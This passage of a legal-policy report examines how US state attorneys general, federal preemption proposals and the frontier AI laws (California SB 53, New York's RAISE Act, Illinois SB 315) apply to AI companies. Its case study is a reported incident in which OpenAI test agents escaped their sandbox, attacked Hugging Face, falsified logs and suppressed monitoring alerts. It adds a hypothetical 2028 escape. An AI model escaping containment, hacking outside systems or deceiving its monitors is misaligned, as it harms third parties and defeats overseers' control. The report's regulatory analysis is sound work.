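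The FTC's proposed policy statement came from the same executive order. Under it, the FTC would treat it as deceptive for an AI company to distort a model's answers toward undisclosed objectives, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's original law as one that could force such distortion, and claimed that federal law overrides a state law "to the extent it conflicts". The digital-rights group EFF (2026) replied that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

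EFF is probably right that a policy statement is too weak a basis for preemption, since it is not a binding rule. Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, most current suits would not conflict with it. States that want ChatGPT to stop flattering users or claiming to be human are asking for more accurate answers. An order that made ChatGPT withhold true information from adults would be a better target for preemption.

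### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

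The bill expressly preserves generally applicable law and protections for minors, so the suits about ChatGPT's users should be able to proceed. California's demand for changes to OpenAI's testing would be more open to challenge if a judge ordered audits or incident reports, because OpenAI could argue that these were new obligations in an area the bill shields from state regulation. The state would answer that the order enforced an existing law against one company.

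That conflict may never arise. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would displace weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. She has not released the full text. A judge would still need a way to decide which law is stricter when, for example, a state requires more audits but the federal law requires better ones.

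Congress could also let states sue while making it harder for them to investigate. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed New York to enforce its fair-lending law against national banks in court, but not to demand their records with its own subpoenas. The justices were interpreting an old banking law that limits who may inspect a national bank. If Congress gave a federal AI agency similar exclusive power to inspect AI companies, attorneys general could lose the subpoenas they use to investigate them.

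The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot displace state law. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised "robust internal controls", CBS News reported. Trump called the accord "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The accord might even help a state. If a company advertised that it was following the accord while ignoring the promised controls, an attorney general could call the claim deceptive. But the promise is so broad that the company could easily dispute what it meant.

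### The attorneys general ask Congress to regulate

On 24 September 2026, 26 attorneys general called on Congress to regulate AI development, citing the Hugging Face attack and similar behavior by Anthropic's and Meta's agents. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists five demands:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks
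- a government response to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who do not have to maximize profit
- international cooperation to pace AI's progress and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for states to enforce the federal rules.

The attorneys general wrote that they were using existing state laws but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026) reported that they also quoted calls for government action from OpenAI and Anthropic.

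The signers came from the District of Columbia, American Samoa and 24 states. Eight of the states are in the West (Arizona, California, Colorado, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington), seven in the Northeast (Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and Vermont), five in the South (Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Virginia) and four in the Midwest (Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin). The signers called themselves bipartisan, but Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond appears to have been the only Republican among the state signers.

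Of the twelve states that have sued OpenAI, only Arizona, California and Oregon signed the request for Congress to supervise the AI industry. The other nine all have Republican attorneys general. They may have wanted to avoid disagreeing publicly with Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, or they may simply dislike federal regulation. More Republican attorneys general have sued an AI company than have asked Congress to supervise the industry.

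The letter's last demand is also the hardest to win support for, because companies usually want relief from state rules in exchange for accepting federal ones. As a compromise, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser accepts in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment* that Congress could preempt state regulation if the federal rules were strong and state attorneys general could enforce them.

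### One regulator or many enforcers

The case for one national regulator is strongest for the most dangerous models. A specialist agency could examine a model before release, use classified evidence about foreign threats and apply the same tests to every developer. State lawyers usually act after something has gone wrong. Their suits could also lead to conflicting orders. One state might require ChatGPT to alert a teenager's parents, while another protected the privacy of the conversation.

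Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sees a similar conflict between laws that require websites to check ages and laws that limit the personal data they may keep. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that such differences hurt small companies most. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many of the bills concern narrow subjects such as deepfakes, so the total exaggerates how many rules apply to a frontier developer's research. The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it forecasts from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

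One argument for having many enforcers is that a single regulator could lose its budget, depend too much on the industry or take orders from a president who calls AI's dangers a hoax. With 50 attorneys general, a company has to persuade far more people not to enforce the law. States can also try different rules before Congress chooses one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year pause on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

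Enforcement can be poor even with many enforcers. Attorneys general may all pursue OpenAI because it is famous, while nobody investigates a less familiar developer. A small state may also settle early, on terms the company can then cite as a standard elsewhere.

Some of the disagreement disappears if Washington and the states do different jobs. In November 2026, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks and that states keep governing AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, Washington would mainly handle an escaped agent that breaks into an Australian government website, and the states would mainly handle a misleading advertisement for ChatGPT. The Hugging Face attack would be harder to assign because a California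 company endangered businesses everywhere.

Congress could also write the standard and let both federal and state officials enforce it, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998. State attorneys general can sue under that law, but they must normally notify the FTC first. They also can't sue a company over a violation while a federal case over the same violation is pending. If Congress copied that restriction for AI, a weak federal case could delay a stronger one from California.

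## What new statutes add to an attorney general's powers

Attorneys general have mostly had to apply older laws to AI, but three states have now passed laws for frontier developers and made their attorneys general responsible for enforcing them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The three laws mainly require companies to explain how they manage risk and then do what they said. None sets its own limit on what a company may train. California has also passed separate laws to protect children from chatbots.

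### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and comply with it
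- review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it
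- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

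The company writes its own framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the company responds to incidents and manages the risk that a model will get around internal oversight. But the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A company with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is at most $1 million, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

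If OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, California Attorney General Rob Bonta can insist on a yearly review, which the 2025 agreements did not require.

Bonta may learn more from employees than from the companies' own reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to stop certain employees from warning the attorney general, or to punish them for it. It protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An OpenAI safety employee who had recognized the danger in the agents' messages in May 2026 could perhaps have told Bonta weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

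An employee who suffers retaliation for a warning can sue. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning. Late amendments removed contractors from these protections, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board, so the reports could help an attorney general prove what those directors knew.

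### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois followed California's model but chose shorter deadlines and higher penalties. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compare the main terms.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Company disclosure statements in 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
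| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can sue | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Both newer laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, but SB 53 does not, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company cannot avoid these laws by moving its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover practically every major developer in the world, because users in the three states can access those developers' models.

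California's 15-day reporting period begins when a company discovers an incident. Illinois's 72-hour period begins when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. Illinois companies report directly to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with other agencies but does not have to. Attorney General Bonta could therefore depend on that office to learn of an incident that only he can penalize.

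Illinois' main addition is an annual independent audit. A large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it is complying with the law's framework requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the results, the developer must publish a redacted report and send a copy to the attorney general, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which analyzed the bill before the governor signed it.

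OpenAI allowed a much narrower outside review after the Hugging Face attack. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The groups also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. An Illinois auditor would have to check the company's compliance whether or not it wanted the results published. But the company would still hire the auditor, who would mostly compare its conduct with the company's own framework.

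### California's chatbot laws for children

California's chatbot laws regulate how chatbots interact with users, and they can apply to companies too small for SB 53 to cover. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

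Bonta supported a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, providing therapy or having sexually explicit conversations. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* reported that the bill would have let him seek up to $25,000 per violation and allowed parents to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

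The state has since enacted SB 1119, on children's safety with companion chatbots, and SB 867, on toys that contain chatbots. Neither had taken effect when Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in autumn 2026, but he said his office was ready to enforce both, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

A duty as specific as the three-hour reminder is easier to enforce than OpenAI's 2025 promise to take "measures" to protect teens.

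### Why OpenAI may not have had to report the attack

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Yet the attack seems like an obvious case for an incident-reporting law.

SB 53 defines four types of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or the results of a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to produce it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

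In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all these conditions. In July there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide their actions. The attack also caused no injuries and limited financial damage, which made it hard to connect to 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

The evaluation condition was less of an obstacle. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behavior in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and apparently did not intend to make its agents deceive it or attack a real company.

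Evidence that emerged after Snow's statement strengthens the case for a report. METR found in August that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Bonta could take a different view of what OpenAI had to report, though the company could cite Snow's statement to show that it had acted reasonably.

Lawmakers had narrowed SB 53's reporting duty through late amendments, which limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

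Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would need another reason to revisit that definition.

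In August, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. The company's leaders had opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed escapes by then, none of which triggered SB 53.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Bonta is not known to have brought a separate claim under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behavior in such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

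OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but has not announced an investigation of the complaint.

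This dispute would be a difficult first case because a judge would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it broke the promise. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said SB 53 basically requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. A company can write a vague plan and later interpret it in its own favor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

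### How a published framework helps in a consumer-protection case

Before SB 53, an AI company could avoid making false safety promises by making none. The law now requires large developers to publish their safety plans, so state lawyers have a dated document to compare with what a company does.

California alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape from its test environment within minutes on 20 September 2026, but that the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If OpenAI's framework had promised to stop a run automatically whenever an agent escaped, the delay could have supported a penalty for breaking that promise. If the company had also told the public that it was following the framework, Bonta could have sued over a misleading statement.

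SB 53 preserves the state's rights under other laws, and those laws cover some conduct that SB 53 excuses. A false statement made reasonably and in good faith does not violate SB 53, but it can still be misleading under California's Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 itself gives Bonta only penalties, but he could also argue that breaking it is an unlawful business practice under the older law, and then ask for an injunction.

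But SB 53's penalties are much larger for each incident. If a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the maximum under SB 53 would be $80 million (80 × $1 million), compared with $400,000 under the Unfair Competition Law. To win $80 million, the state would have to show that OpenAI had illegally failed to report each incident or had broken its framework each time. The Office of Emergency Services' reading of the law makes the reporting claims difficult.

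Companies can also respond by promising less. KQED reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to a safety index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change on time.

### One incident under five sets of laws

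Suppose that on 1 March 2028, agents escape from an OpenAI test onto the internet and break into a software company. They falsify their logs and cause $2 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. On 8 March, OpenAI discovers what happened and does not announce it. This table assumes that the current laws and the 2025 agreements remain in force.

| Law | What the attorney general learns, and when | What the office can demand | Main difficulty |
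| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity law and California's memorandum | Perhaps the basic facts, at a quarterly meeting up to three months later | Records and testimony from the nonprofit's directors; a court order if they neglected their duties | OpenAI has no specific duty to mention the incident |
| Consumer-protection law | Nothing, unless a victim, employee or journalist reveals it | Documents, penalties and an injunction | The state must find a misleading statement or an unfair practice |
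| Nuisance law | Nothing, unless someone reveals it | An order to make the testing safe | One victim may not be enough to show harm to the public |
| California's SB 53 | A short report to the emergency office by 23 March, if the incident qualifies; the attorney general may not see it | Up to $1 million for a missing report or a broken framework | OpenAI can deny that the risk of catastrophe increased |
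| Illinois' SB 315 | A report by 11 March, if the incident qualifies; otherwise perhaps an audit report in 2029 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The auditor relies mainly on OpenAI's own framework |

The falsified logs would give the states a good argument that OpenAI had to report this incident. But California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. If OpenAI decided the incident did not qualify in one state, it would probably not report it to the other two either.

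An incident report would also contain little detail. California requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company would not have to explain how the agents escaped or say whether employees had seen warnings. The attorney general would still need a subpoena to learn that, and early notice would not guarantee that one is issued quickly.

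The confidential summaries of internal risks might mention the escape, but companies must summarize only the assessments they make. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward a company for assessing less. The framework provides some protection because it must describe how the company assesses internal risks, so a company that skipped a promised assessment would violate its framework.

An Illinois audit could reveal more about the failure, but probably much later. If the auditor delivered its report to OpenAI on 15 January 2029, the attorney general would receive a redacted copy by 14 February, almost a year after the escape.

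### Is existing law enough?

Few of the officials involved argue that attorneys general need no new laws. Bonta came close in September 2025, when he said that antitrust, consumer-protection and criminal laws all applied to AI. He said "We're interested in the outcome" and left it to OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025).

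That approach is reasonable for many problems with a product on the market, because a state can see the harm and demand a change. In the 2028 example, the state learns of the harm only after it has happened, and OpenAI might succeed in keeping it private. Existing law would let an attorney general sue, as Bonta did in 2026, but would do little to reveal the next incident.

By September 2026 Bonta was using existing law while he and other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that in the meantime, California's suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards, and OpenAI might have to produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that the public may not see much of that account if the case settles before trial.

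*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) calls for enforceable national standards to replace companies' discretion, while Arnold and Llerena want states to require reports about a wider range of incidents and to give regulators the power to investigate and to refine the rules.

Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, also asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development that outsiders would verify. They expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act, but said the pact would not replace legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

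The 2028 example supports passing a new law only if that law is broader than SB 53. If companies had to report any unauthorized entry into an outside system, OpenAI could not avoid reporting the break-in by disputing the risk of a catastrophe. The attorney general could then use the older laws to investigate and sue.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in objecting that California singled it out, but Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern about fairness. They write that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. When KQED reported on the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment.

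In the 2028 example, that imbalance would give OpenAI a reason to stay silent. A broader reporting duty for every large developer would remove much of the advantage of staying silent and address part of OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

The objection that enforcement without rules is unpredictable is weak if OpenAI broke a clear promise in its own framework. It is stronger if the state alleges only that the test environment was not secure enough, because none of the three frontier laws sets a technical standard for securing test environments. OpenAI could follow its framework exactly, pass its Illinois audit and still face a nuisance suit in California.
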